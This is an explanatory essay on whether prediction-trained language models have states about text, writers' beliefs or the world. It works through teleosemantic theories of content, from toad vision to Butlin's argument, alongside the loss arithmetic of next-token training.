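# Whether prediction training makes model states about text or about the world

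## What does it mean to ask whether a model's states are about text or the world?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability for each word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A model learns mostly from text that people wrote about things like cities, illnesses, court cases and each other. Its internal activity therefore comes to vary with the words, the people who chose them and what those people were writing about. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which of these the activity represents.

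In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads to more Chinese words, never to a horse or a river. Harnad was criticizing an earlier kind of AI program, which handled symbols by explicit rules. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises the same worry about models that learn from text. If they receive only the word "horse", how could anything inside them be about a horse?

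### Tokens, states and training

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token's vector picks up information from other tokens in the text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where the vector for "it" can pick up the information that "it" means the class. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. After "So long and thanks for", an example from Jurafsky and Martin's (2026) textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, a model might give 44% to "all" and 33% to "the".

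The vectors are the model's internal activity, and a state is a pattern in that activity. States change with each new text. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how one layer's vectors turn into the next layer's, and they change only in training.

Suppose a model has just processed the words "The capital of Australia is". Its internal state now shapes the probabilities it gives to "Canberra", "Sydney" and every other possible continuation. We can ask whether that state is about the text or about the world.

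Whether a model's states are about text or the world may depend on how training produced them. In pretraining, developers run the model over text from websites, books and computer code, often trillions of words, and repeatedly adjust its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Fine-tuning is any later training. Typically, developers first train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, then on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Training on these judgements may change what the states are about.

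A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, so we start there. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining equips the model with knowledge and later training gives it access to that knowledge. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

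### Content and error

A state's content is what the state is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a belief that spring is coming, which is about spring coming. Content determines when a state is correct and when it is in error, so this belief is wrong if spring is not coming. Philosophers emphasize the possibility of error because a state that nothing could make wrong does not represent anything.

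A state does not have content in this sense just because it correlates with something. Smoke correlates with fire because fire causes it, so a person who sees smoke can learn that there is a fire. But smoke from a stage machine is not a false statement about a fire. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but this does not mean the snow knows about the wildlife.

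It also doesn't help to say that a state is about whatever causes it, because then the state could never be wrong. Suppose flies set off a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees sometimes do too. If the state is about its causes, it is about flies-or-bees, and the frog can never mistake a bee for a fly. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pressed this objection in the 1980s, calling it the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats it as a problem that every theory of representation has to address.

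The usual remedy appeals to function. Neurons in V1, an early visual area of the brain, respond to edges in the scene. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that evolution selected these neurons because their activity correlated with real edges, so detecting edges became their function. A neuron that fires with no edge in view then misrepresents, roughly as a heart with an irregular beat malfunctions. In history-based theories like this one, a state's content depends on what evolution, learning or training selected it for. A well-known difficulty for these theories is explaining why the content is the edge in the scene and not the pattern of light on the retina.

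In a Brains Blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a system's states can have content even if the system has no mind, no understanding of language and no consciousness. The content of a model's states is also separate from the public meaning of what the model prints. The sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false in English whether a model or a printer fault produces it, because English speakers give the words their meaning. Some of the philosophers Millière and Buckner survey hold that a model's outputs also get their meaning from people, because the model learned from text that people wrote to mean something. That could be true even if every state inside the model were about word patterns.

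Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium* finds a marked lack of agreement across neuroscience and AI about what "representation" means. Machine learning researchers often use the word for any pattern of activity that correlates with some feature of the input, so a report that a network "represents" something may establish a correlation without addressing whether the network's state can be wrong.

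### Three things the state could be about

The state that follows "The capital of Australia is" has at least three candidate contents.

The state could be about words, specifically which tokens tend to follow in passages like this one. It is then correct if the weights it gives to "Canberra" and "Sydney" match how often each follows in such passages, and wrong if they do not. A single surprising continuation does not make the state wrong. If three in ten such passages continue with "Sydney", a state that gives "Sydney" a three in ten chance is correct even when "Sydney" turns up.

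The state could be about which city the writer believes is the capital. A state that points to Sydney is then correct if the writer believes the capital is Sydney, even though that belief is false, and wrong if the writer believes it is Canberra.

The state could instead be about Australia, in which case it is wrong if it points to Sydney, regardless of who wrote the passage or which word comes next.

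Most people who write about the capital of Australia know which city it is and write what they think, so the three candidates usually lead to the same answer. Distinguishing them requires slightly contrived passages.

| Passage | State points to | If about the words | If about the writer's belief | If about the capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essay by a child who thinks the capital is Sydney; essays like it usually put "Sydney" | Sydney | correct | correct | error |
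| The same essay | Canberra | error | error | correct |
| Joke quiz by someone who knows better; quizzes like it usually put "Sydney" | Sydney | correct | error | error |
| Fact-checked article whose writer privately thinks the capital is Sydney; articles like it put "Canberra" | Sydney | error | correct | error |

The question is hard to settle by observation because, in ordinary cases, a state that correlates with one of the three also correlates with the other two. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a mapping between a model's states and some state of affairs does not show that the model represents that state of affairs, because different models can have similar internal geometry while responding to different properties of their input.

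### What pretraining rewards

The training objective may determine whether a model's states are about text or the world. Pretraining adjusts the weights to lower a single number, the loss, which is an average over all the tokens in the text. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, measured in nats. It is 0 nats for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01.

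Now suppose that 70% of writers who begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney", and that nothing earlier in the passage gives a clue as to which kind of writer this is. (Count each city's name as one token.) If the model gives "Canberra" the probability q and "Sydney" the rest, its average loss at this point is

0.7 × (−ln q) + 0.3 × (−ln(1 − q)).

The expression is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), that is, when q = 0.7. The best prediction copies the split among the writers:

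- At q = 0.7 the loss is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204, or about 0.61 nats.
- At q = 0.99 it is 0.7 × 0.010 + 0.3 × 4.605, or about 1.39 nats.

So a model that puts 99% on the true answer gets more than twice the penalty of a model that reproduces the writers' mistakes in the right proportion. It also does worse than a model that splits its probability evenly between the two cities, which gets a penalty of 0.69. Nearly all of the first model's penalty comes from the 30% of cases in which the writer put "Sydney", to which the model gave almost no probability.

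In general, the average loss equals a fixed amount plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data (*Know When You're Wrong*, 2026). In the Canberra case the fixed amount is 0.61. It comes from the variation among the writers, and no model can remove it without further clues. The 99% model's loss is 0.78 higher because its probabilities differ from the frequencies in the data.

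The 70/30 split is there to make the arithmetic easy. Real models have little trouble with this question. For example, in a sample output from *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), a fine-tuned model with only half a billion weights answers "Canberra". But the same arithmetic applies to any question on which writers differ.

It also applies whatever the reason for the difference. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyzes a formal case in which a share ρ of the text is truthful and the rest gives one of n possible answers at random. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of text apart predicts best by giving the true answer a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. With two cities and 40% truthful text, that probability is 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7. The split is again 70/30, even though no writer believes that the capital is Sydney, since 40% know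 the answer and the other 60% guess.

The loss rewards output that matches what writers wrote, and several internal arrangements could produce the same output. One model might store how often each city's name follows these words. Another might have a state that registers what this sort of writer is likely to believe. A third might have a state that registers Canberra as the capital, together with a separate estimate that three writers in ten will write something else. All three give 70/30 and score 0.61, so the loss does not distinguish them, although the third model seems to contain something about Australia that the first lacks.

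Millière and Buckner warn against inferring "all the model does is predict tokens" from "pretraining minimises prediction error", which they call the redescription fallacy. The objective used to train a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. This point rebuts a bad argument for the view that a model's states are only about text, but it doesn't support the view that they are about the world, since a model could in principle predict well from word frequencies alone.

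Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that a pretrained model's states represent the world, and even that the model has built a world model, an internal structure that mirrors part of its subject matter. But they argue that the training objective requires those states only to fit the training data. A false but simpler picture of the world might help prediction more than a true one, and the states that make it up would then be serving their purpose. A false belief, however, is defective simply for being false. They conclude that a model that has only been pretrained may have no beliefs, though they allow that fine-tuning for truthfulness could change this.

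Their argument distinguishes a state being false from a state failing at its job. For example, when a person who is not a head chef imagines being one, the imagining is false but nothing has gone wrong with it. But the argument assumes, without trying to show, that the model's states are about the world. That assumption is in doubt on a history-based theory, where a state gets its content from its job. If the job is only to improve predictions of text, it is not obvious how the state came to be about Australia.

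### Why the answer matters

Whether a model's states are about text or the world affects what counts as the model's mistake. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* includes a sample answer from a model trained with the paper's method. The answer correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital, but places it on the northern coast with a population of over 3 million. Canberra is inland, in the south-east, and has about half a million people. Those claims are false on either view, but whether a state inside the model was also wrong depends on what the state is about. If the state behind "northern coast" is about Canberra, it was wrong. If it is about how descriptions of Australian cities usually run, it may have been quite accurate, and the problem is that someone used a predictor of descriptions as a source of facts.

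Much the same goes for attempts to read a model's states directly with a probe, a small separate model that researchers train to read a given fact off the network's activity. Suppose a probe reads "Canberra" off the state in the running example. The probe has found something like the model's own answer to a geography question if the state is about the capital, but an estimate of opinion if the state is about writers. Nobody could tell the difference on easy questions. It would show on questions that most writers get wrong, which are the ones where an independent reading would be worth having.

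Millière and Buckner describe a way to check whether a misrepresentation caused a particular error. In their example, a model is given a sentence with a singular subject and wrongly predicts a plural verb. Researchers first check whether a probe classifies the model's internal state as "plural". If it does, they shift the state towards "singular", leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the model now predicts the right verb. If so, there is some evidence that the model misrepresented the subject's number and that this caused the error. But the method needs an external standard of correctness, which Millière and Buckner say only a theory of content can provide. The experiment alone would not show what the Canberra state represents, because shifting it from Sydney to Canberra should shift the prediction whether the right label for the original state is "the capital is Sydney", "this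 writer thinks it is Sydney" or "the next word is probably Sydney".

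## How do history-based theories decide between near and far causes?

History-based theories take their standard of correctness from biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why evolution kept hearts, so pumping is the heart's function. A thing's selected function is the effect that explains why evolution, learning or training kept things of its kind. Teleosemantics is the main family of theories that explain content in terms of such functions.

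Many defenders of teleosemantics allow functions that come from learning as well as from evolution. Some hold that a process can create functions just by keeping some items and discarding others, without copying or breeding. Pretraining is closer to this than to evolution, since developers repeatedly adjust one set of weights. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training can do for a language model what natural selection does for an animal. Even if it can, we still need to know whether the resulting functions concern text or the world. Philosophers have mostly studied that problem using the example of toads.

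### Worms and images of worms

When a worm crawls past a toad, the T5(2) cells in the toad's midbrain become active and the toad snaps. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson lists the steps between the worm and the cells' activity. Light travels from the worm to the eye and forms a worm-shaped image on the retina, and the optic nerve carries a signal to the midbrain.

The simplest history-based theory is that the cells' activity is about whatever the toad's visual system has the function of responding to. Toads whose cells responded to worms ate better and left more offspring, so the activity should be about worms. But the cells did this only by responding to worm-shaped images. The philosopher Karen Neander accepts that if evolution selects a system for doing one thing by means of another, it selects the system for doing both. The visual system then has both functions,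 so the activity seems to be about the image as much as the worm.

Whether a state is about a near or a far cause determines what counts as an error. Suppose a toad snaps at a strip of cardboard. If the toad's state is about worms, it is in error, but if it is about worm-shaped images, it is correct, because there is such an image on the retina. Philosophers call the image a proximal cause and the worm a distal one, and they call the problem of choosing between them the distality problem.

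A different dispute concerns which property of the worm the toad represents. The cells might be about worms, food, or small elongated things that move lengthwise. Neander prefers the last of these. Balthazar explains in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* that moving cardboard of the right shape sets the cells off, and food of the wrong shape does not. Other philosophers think the content is food. Both sides assume that the cells are about something in front of the toad, which the distality problem puts in doubt. Likewise, asking whether a language model's state is about rain or about bad weather generally assumes that the state is about the weather rather than the writer or the words, which is the distality question.

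Correlation cannot show that the cells' activity is about the worm rather than the image. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián object to theories on which a state is about whatever it statistically depends on most, because these theories imply that states are about their near causes. A worm in the dark forms no image, and cardboard can form one without a worm, so the cells' activity follows the image more closely than the worm. This difference is even greater for a language model, because it computes its states from the text alone.

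To see what the proposed solutions imply for a language model, suppose a model has a state that becomes active after "It's pouring outside", "She shook out her umbrella on the step", and many other sentences about rain. The state raises the probability of continuations such as "wet" and "puddles". If one of these sentences comes from a diary, the rain caused the writer to believe it was raining, the belief caused the sentence, and the sentence caused the state.

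### Many routes to one state

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state can be about a far cause if more than one route connects them. He began with a case of only one route, sea bacteria containing tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead the bacteria upwards to their death. The magnets have then failed if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske concluded that when there is only one route, nothing determines which of these functions the magnets have.

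In Garson's example, a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either one produces the same state in its brain. Because both produce it equally well, the state is not specifically about the sight or the sound, which have the snake in common.

One objection is that the state could be about "a snake-like sight or a rattling sound". This is a version of Fodor's disjunction problem, with a list of near causes in place of flies and bees. Adding more routes doesn't help, since the list can always include their near causes too.

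Dretske answered that some animals can learn new ways to detect the same thing. If a rat learns to associate a certain smell with rattlesnakes, the smell will put it in the same state as seeing a snake does. Since the sights, sounds and smells that trigger this state can change over the rat's life, "snake" remains a correct description of what the state represents, while no fixed list of those stimuli does.

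One objection to this answer is that if only learning can rule out the list of near causes, then inborn perceptual states, perhaps including the toad's worm detector, have no definite content. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that the appeal to learning doesn't even show how error is possible, which was the reason for introducing functions. Another worry is that the list is finite on any given day, so the state could be about today's list today and a longer list next month. Garson replies that content has to follow function, and that the rat's mechanism has the function of responding to whatever stimuli the rat's learning recruits, not to any particular list.

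The rain state does well on Dretske's test because people can report rain in indefinitely many ways, and a text can add a new route by defining a word. Suppose a model reads "In her village they called rain 'blick'. It was blicking when she left." If the rain state becomes active at "blicking", the definition has added a route that may never have occurred in training. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as real but temporary learning, even though the model's weights have not changed. They cite evidence that its effect is equivalent to a kind of weight adjustment.

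Open-ended learning rules out a particular list of sentences as what the state is about, but it doesn't show that the state is about the weather. The look of a rattlesnake and its rattle have little in common except the snake, so once we reject the list, the snake is the only candidate left. Sentences about rain have more in common than the rain, because the diarists who wrote them believed that it was raining, and the same sorts of words, such as talk of puddles, tend to follow them. Sentences with "blicking" fit this pattern too, since text that contains the word, after the definition, continues as text about rain does. Tending to come before such words is a single property, however many sentences have it, so rejecting the list doesn't rule it out. The state could still be about this property of the text, the writer's belief or the weather.

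### One-way information

Neander wanted a solution that would also work for inborn perception. Her theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, has two conditions for a perceptual state to be about a far cause C and not a nearer cause P:

1. Evolution selected the system for producing the state in response to C.
2. If evolution also selected the system for producing the state in response to P, it did so because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

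The toad meets both conditions because it responded to worms by responding to worm-shaped images, and not the other way around.

Garson puts the same idea in terms of information. On Neander's definition, an effect carries information about its cause, so the image carries information about the worm, but not vice versa. When information runs only one way between two candidates, the content is the farther one.

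Neander's rule can make a state about something too far away. Garson recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Schulte about an insect that turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, so they evolve to snap at these insects only when the insects are red. Because the redness carries information about the potassium, and the toads' ancestors survived because of the potassium, Neander's rule implies that the toad's state is about potassium. But Neander held that perception represents the surfaces of things, and the potassium is inside the insect.

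Under the information version of the rule, the content of the diary sentence should be the weather rather than the writer's belief. The sentence carries information about the belief, and the belief carries information about the weather, but neither relation holds in reverse. The content might even be something further back, since rain carries information about the weather front that brought it.

The condition that selection must have favoured responding to C stops the content from extending to ever more distant causes. This condition is hard to apply to a language model. Toads benefited from catching worms, so their responses to images were a means of responding to worms. The rain state's responses to sentences were a means of predicting the next token, but whether they were also a means of responding to rain is in dispute, and the direction of information does not settle it. The two versions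 of Neander's rule therefore agree about the toad but can give different answers for text.

Neander's theory also rules out the next token, one of the near candidates, as the content of a model's state. The theory requires the content to be a possible cause of the state, and the next token comes after the state. If a state is about text, then on her theory it is about the text so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a similar difficulty with thoughts about tomorrow, which tomorrow cannot have caused. Neander could set that case aside because her theory covers only perception, but prediction can't be set aside for a pretrained model, because predicting is all it does.

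### Constancy

Schulte keeps Neander's basic framework but replaces her second condition. His 2018 theory relies on constancy mechanisms, which produce the same state in response to the same feature of an object even when the sensory input varies greatly. Balthazar quotes his example of an object 1 cm high. The object's image spans 2° of the toad's visual field at a distance and 32° up close, and the cells become active either way. Every time the cells helped the toad's ancestors get food, a small elongated moving object was present, but the kind of image varied.

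Schulte adds two conditions. Under the naturalness condition, a state's content is the least disjunctive of its candidate causes, which rules out "an image of 2° or 3° or 4°" and so on. Under the immediacy condition, if two causes are equally natural, the content is the nearer one, so the toad's state in the potassium case is about redness.

Garson raises three objections. First, constancy is only a special case of Dretske's many routes, usually limited to a single sensory modality, and Schulte's argument for it supports the general version equally well. Second, the naturalness condition gives the right answer but does not follow from any deeper principle. Third, immediacy addresses the wrong problem. Redness and containing potassium are properties of the same insect, so choosing between them settles which property the toad represents, whereas the distality problem is about which object it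 represents.

Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that these criticisms fail. He adds that Dretske's solution, which Garson prefers, faces an empirical problem and a problem about response functions that change. The kangaroo rat illustrates the second problem. If learning a smell gives the rat's mechanism a new function, then it had a different function before, and the finite list seems to return. Garson's answer is that the function never changed, because it was always to respond to whatever learning recruits. That makes the function rather abstract, but it seems to me no worse than adding naturalness as a separate condition.

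Balthazar points out that Schulte's argument needs more than a capacity for constancy. The near causes must also have varied during selection, while the far cause was always present. Suppose a species evolved under perfectly steady light, so that a given colour always sent the same light to the eye. Its visual system might be able to cope with changing light, but that ability would have played no part in its survival. The same near cause would have been present every time, so there would be no more reason to count the far cause as the content than the near one.

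Pretraining easily supplies the variation, since the text describes rain in a great many ways. (Schulte's theory concerns perception, so applying it to text is already a stretch.) But novels, jokes and hypothetical examples also describe rain that never fell, and the rain state helps to predict "puddles" in all of them. The toad's ancestors also snapped at things that weren't food, but those snaps provided no food and so don't help explain why the cells survived. A correct prediction in a novel, however, lowers the loss just as much as one in a diary, so the novels are part of the history that gave the state its function.

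Even if the training text had consisted only of honest diaries, the immediacy condition would favour the writer's belief over the weather. "The writer believes it is raining" is about as natural as "it is raining", and the belief is nearer to the state. Garson's complaint about immediacy does not apply here, because the writer and the weather are different objects, so choosing between them is a real distality problem. The text is nearer than either, so if "text that tends to be followed by talk of puddles" is natural enough, the state is about text. One could object that this phrase is only a name for an endless list of wordings, but then the state would be about the writer's belief, still not the weather.

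### What the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau look instead at what happens after a state occurs. A consumer is the part of a system that uses a state for its own job, such as the mechanism that makes a frog or toad snap. For Millikan, a state's content is the condition that had to match the state for its consumers to succeed in the way that explains why they survived. The snapping mechanism survived because it got food into the animal. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary of the argument, neither a retinal image nor the light from a fly can feed a frog. The content is therefore food within reach, even if the state is inborn and has only one causal route leading to it.

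According to Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016), if a consumer responds to a state with behaviour B, and its purpose is to achieve an end E, then the state represents whatever condition C ensures that B leads to E. His example is the vervet monkey, which looks up when another monkey gives the eagle alarm. Even if clouds or aeroplanes trigger most of these alarms, the call still means "eagle", because looking up was useful only when there was an eagle. A state can therefore be about something that is usually absent when the state occurs.

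Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is a hard case for this view. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red. The climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. By Millikan's test, the state is about the absence of snorf. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result, but a critic can fairly object that it describes why the state survived and leaves out what the kimu sees.

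In a language model, the consumer of the rain state is the later layers, together with the final step that turns vectors into probabilities. It raises the probability of words like "puddles", and its purpose in pretraining is to give a high probability to the next token. The condition that ensures it succeeds is that the next token is a word of the kind whose probability went up or, over many passages, that such words follow as often as the model predicts. Rain does not ensure success, because a diarist on a wet day may go on to write about lunch. Nor is rain necessary, since the prediction works equally well for fictional rain in a novel. The same theory that counts the worm as the content of the toad's state therefore seems to count only words as the content of the model's state. Unlike Neander's theory, it allows the next token itself to be the content, because it does not require the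 content to have caused the state.

However, Papineau's theory may still allow the state to be about rain. He allows for consumers whose job is to produce further representations. In vision, one mechanism detects edges and another uses its output to represent a whole object. The edge detector's states are about edges because the next mechanism treats them in ways that suit edges. Similarly, later layers of a model might use the rain state to infer that a cricket match is off, that the roads are slippery and that the ground under a tree is still dry. They would then be treating the state in a way that suits rain.

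Papineau also holds that a part's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. A heart that pumps well has performed its function even if the lungs fail and no oxygen reaches the body. By the same reasoning, a layer that correctly infers that the match is cancelled has performed its function even if the writer then changes the subject.

But for Papineau, the representation of the object also gets its content from whatever uses it next. In an animal, this chain of uses ends in a movement that fails if there is nothing to catch, whereas in a pretrained model it ends in the probability of a token. So we need a reason to describe the layer's job as working out whether the match has been cancelled rather than as raising the probability of "cancelled". Training scores the final probabilities and does not separately score whether the layer is right about the match.

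### What gets scored

The toad and the language model differ in what selection acted on. Toads survived by eating worms. If worm-shaped images had kept forming on their retinas with no worms behind them, the toads would have starved, and evolution would not have kept the cells that respond to those images. Any explanation of why the cells exist therefore has to include the worms as well as the images.

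Suppose a random process had produced exactly the same training text in a world with no weather and no diarists. The loss on every token would have been the same, and so would every adjustment to the weights, so the rain state would still have formed. We can therefore explain why training kept the state by referring only to the text.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's definition of success. An outcome counts as a success if past outcomes of that kind helped create or reinforce the behaviour that produces them. Pretraining corrects the network against the next word in the text, so on this definition success is predicting that word. Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting the next token the model's "proximate function" and hold that it is not enough by itself to connect the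 model's states to the world.

The thought experiment shows that the world makes no further difference to training once the text is fixed, but it is less decisive than it looks because it leaves the patterns in the text unexplained. Talk of puddles follows talk of rain because rain makes puddles and people write about what they see. Someone who thinks the rain state is about rain can therefore say that the full explanation of the model's success includes the weather, as the full explanation of the toad's success includes the worm. However, an explanation of the model's success can stop at the text, while there is no such earlier stopping point in the toad's case. History-based theories need a principle for deciding how far back an explanation should go, and philosophers developed the existing principles for cases where the explanation could not stop early.

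Animal learning makes the contrast less sharp. When a rat learns to press a lever for sugar, the sweet taste strengthens the habit before the sugar has given the rat any energy. The reward depends on a near cause, the sugar on the rat's tongue, but it would be odd to conclude that everything the rat learns this way is about its tongue. A defender of the contrast can reply that evolution made sweetness rewarding because sugar fed the rat's ancestors, so the reward also has a far cause. Evolution didn't shape the pretraining loss in this way, so only the people who wrote the text or chose the loss could connect it to a far cause such as the weather.

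## Can being trained to predict words give a state a function beyond words?

We can explain why training kept the rain state by referring only to the text, but the state's function might still be to track rain, if tracking rain is how the model predicts the text. Whether it has that function depends on whether training creates selected functions at all, and on whether part of a system that learned only to predict words can have a function that concerns something other than words.

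### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Developers adjust a model's weights by gradient descent. For each weight, the training program calculates how much the loss would change if the weight were slightly larger. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this on more text.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, and gives "Canberra" the probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) after "The capital of Australia is", and "Sydney" the rest. At w = 0, q is 0.5. If the writer put "Canberra", the slope of the loss is −(1 − q), or −0.5, so with a step size of 0.1 the program adds 0.05 to the weight and q rises to about 0.512. If the writer put "Sydney", the slope is q, or 0.5, so the program subtracts 0.05. As q rises, each "Canberra" adds less and each "Sydney" subtracts more. If 70% of writers put "Canberra", the additions and subtractions balance on average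 when 0.7 × (1 − q) = 0.3 × q, which again gives q = 0.7.

Evolution works on a population in which some members leave more offspring than others, but gradient descent adjusts a single network that doesn't reproduce. Mutations are also random, whereas the training program calculates which way to move each weight. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the lack of randomness is irrelevant, because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal pursuit of it. This argument is rather hasty, since a critic who doubts that gradient descent creates functions will also doubt that it creates a standard of normal working.

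Theories of learning provide a better argument. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, imagine a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. In its brain, cells that respond to red and cells that respond to blue both connect to cells that start feeding. Only eating red things brings food, so the brain keeps the connection for red and loses the one for blue. Garson and Papineau hold that the surviving connection now has the function of causing feeding, even though it never made a copy of itself.

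The philosopher Justine Kingsbury objects that this makes functions too easy to acquire. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but being hard is not their function. Garson and Papineau reply that how fast one rock erodes does not affect the others, whereas connections in a brain compete. They add that selection among connections can build on earlier results, as evolution did in producing the eye.

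The weights of a language model resemble the connections more than the rocks. Once one pathway through the network gives "Canberra" a high probability, little error remains, so training barely adjusts other pathways that could have produced the same answer. Later adjustments also build on earlier ones. However, gradient descent keeps all the weights and strengthens or weakens what they do together, so what persists is a pattern of processing.

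Garson and Papineau count only some learning as selection. When a dog learns that a bell precedes food, connections form between brain cells that are active together, whatever effect those connections have. The new connections get their functions indirectly, from the learning mechanism that evolution selected. Gradient descent is closer to the rat's case, because it changes each weight according to that weight's effect on the loss.

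Shea's theory, which does not require rivals, relies on stabilising processes. These make a system's ways of behaving persist because of what they achieve. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams lists Shea's three kinds: natural selection, behaviour that helps an individual organism to survive, and learning from feedback. Pretraining seems to be the third kind.

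A model still differs in an important way from a rat that learns to press a lever for sugar. The rat's action produces the sugar, but the model's prediction has no effect on the next token, which is already in the text. Only a match between the model's probabilities and the text can reinforce its behaviour. That is enough for learning from feedback, so it seems reasonable to grant that pretraining gives the model's states functions, but it also suggests that those functions concern words.

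Someone who rejects this analogy could argue instead that the functions come from the developers. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that AI systems undergo selection at least as much as other artefacts do, because people choose among designs. But then the functions may depend on what the developers intended to build, which could be a predictor of text or a source of knowledge about the world.

### The case that the functions concern only words

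The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that language models cannot represent the things people write about. His example was GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had trained only to predict text. We can set out the argument in four premises:

1. A state represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about that thing.
2. A part of a system has such a function because the information helps the whole system do what it is supposed to do.
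3. A language model is supposed to continue text in a probable way, because its developers trained it to do that.
4. To continue text in a probable way, a model needs information only about text, such as which words have appeared and which words usually follow them.

Butlin concludes that GPT-3 can represent the word "rash" but not rashes.

This argument does not depend on the model's lack of senses, since Butlin thinks a medical chatbot that received only text could represent a rash on a user's leg, because its job would be to diagnose the user. He considers the objection that people can use GPT-3 to answer factual questions, and replies that a use gives a system's parts the relevant kind of function only if it helped to shape the system. Similarly, people open paint tins with screwdrivers, but this doesn't explain why screwdrivers are shaped as they are.

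Williams supports the third premise by arguing that a pretrained model's behaviour was reinforced only because its continuations were probable. Those continuations are often true as well, but pretraining would not have penalised a probable continuation for being false. In the one-weight model, for example, the program adds 0.05 after "Canberra" because that is the word the writer used, and it would do so even if the capital were Sydney.

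Williams illustrates the difference between the two tasks with an imaginary case. A model has learned to answer "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. Poland then officially moves its capital to Kraków. Nobody retrains the model, and few people have heard the news yet, so most still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model's answer is now a failure if its task is to identify capitals, but still a success if its task is to predict the most likely next word.

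The Warsaw case shows that the tasks have different standards of success, but it does not show which task the model has. In that case, Poland moves its capital after training ends, and on a history-based theory, later events do not change what a state was selected for. If all worms became poisonous tomorrow, the toad's cells would still have the function they got from past worms.

To find out which task training gave the model, we need training cases where the true answer differed from the actual continuation. They differed whenever a writer put "Sydney", as 30% did, and each time training moved the weight towards the false answer. The training history therefore supports Williams's view that the whole model's task is to predict text.

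Other philosophers reach similar conclusions about training on prediction alone. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) finds it difficult to identify a function involving the world in pretraining, because the task is usually just to predict a missing word. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory considers an algorithm that learns a vector for each word. Mallory applies a theory on which a representation's content depends on the systems that use it, and concludes that the vectors describe facts about the contexts where words appear. This is a detailed argument for the text view, but it concerns a much simpler system than a modern language model, which also computes new vectors for each passage it processes.

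Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects more generally that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals selected for things like feeding and fleeing, and that it loses its explanatory force for systems selected to produce adequate language. But a defender of teleosemantics could accept this difference and still apply the theory, concluding that the model's functions concern language.

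The fourth premise is harder to defend than the third. A model whose only task is to predict text might still need information about more than text to do it well.

### Tracking the world in order to predict

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model can have ultimate functions besides its proximate function of predicting the next token. These are broader goals, such as describing the world accurately, that the model achieves by predicting tokens. They think fine-tuning provides the clearest examples, but argue that pretraining can also create functions involving the world.

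Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pretraining strongly favours states that track the causes of the text. There are many more descriptions than situations, so a model needs far fewer weights to infer the situation behind a description and predict from that than to memorize what follows each description. On their account, the states that training favours then have the function of tracking those causes.

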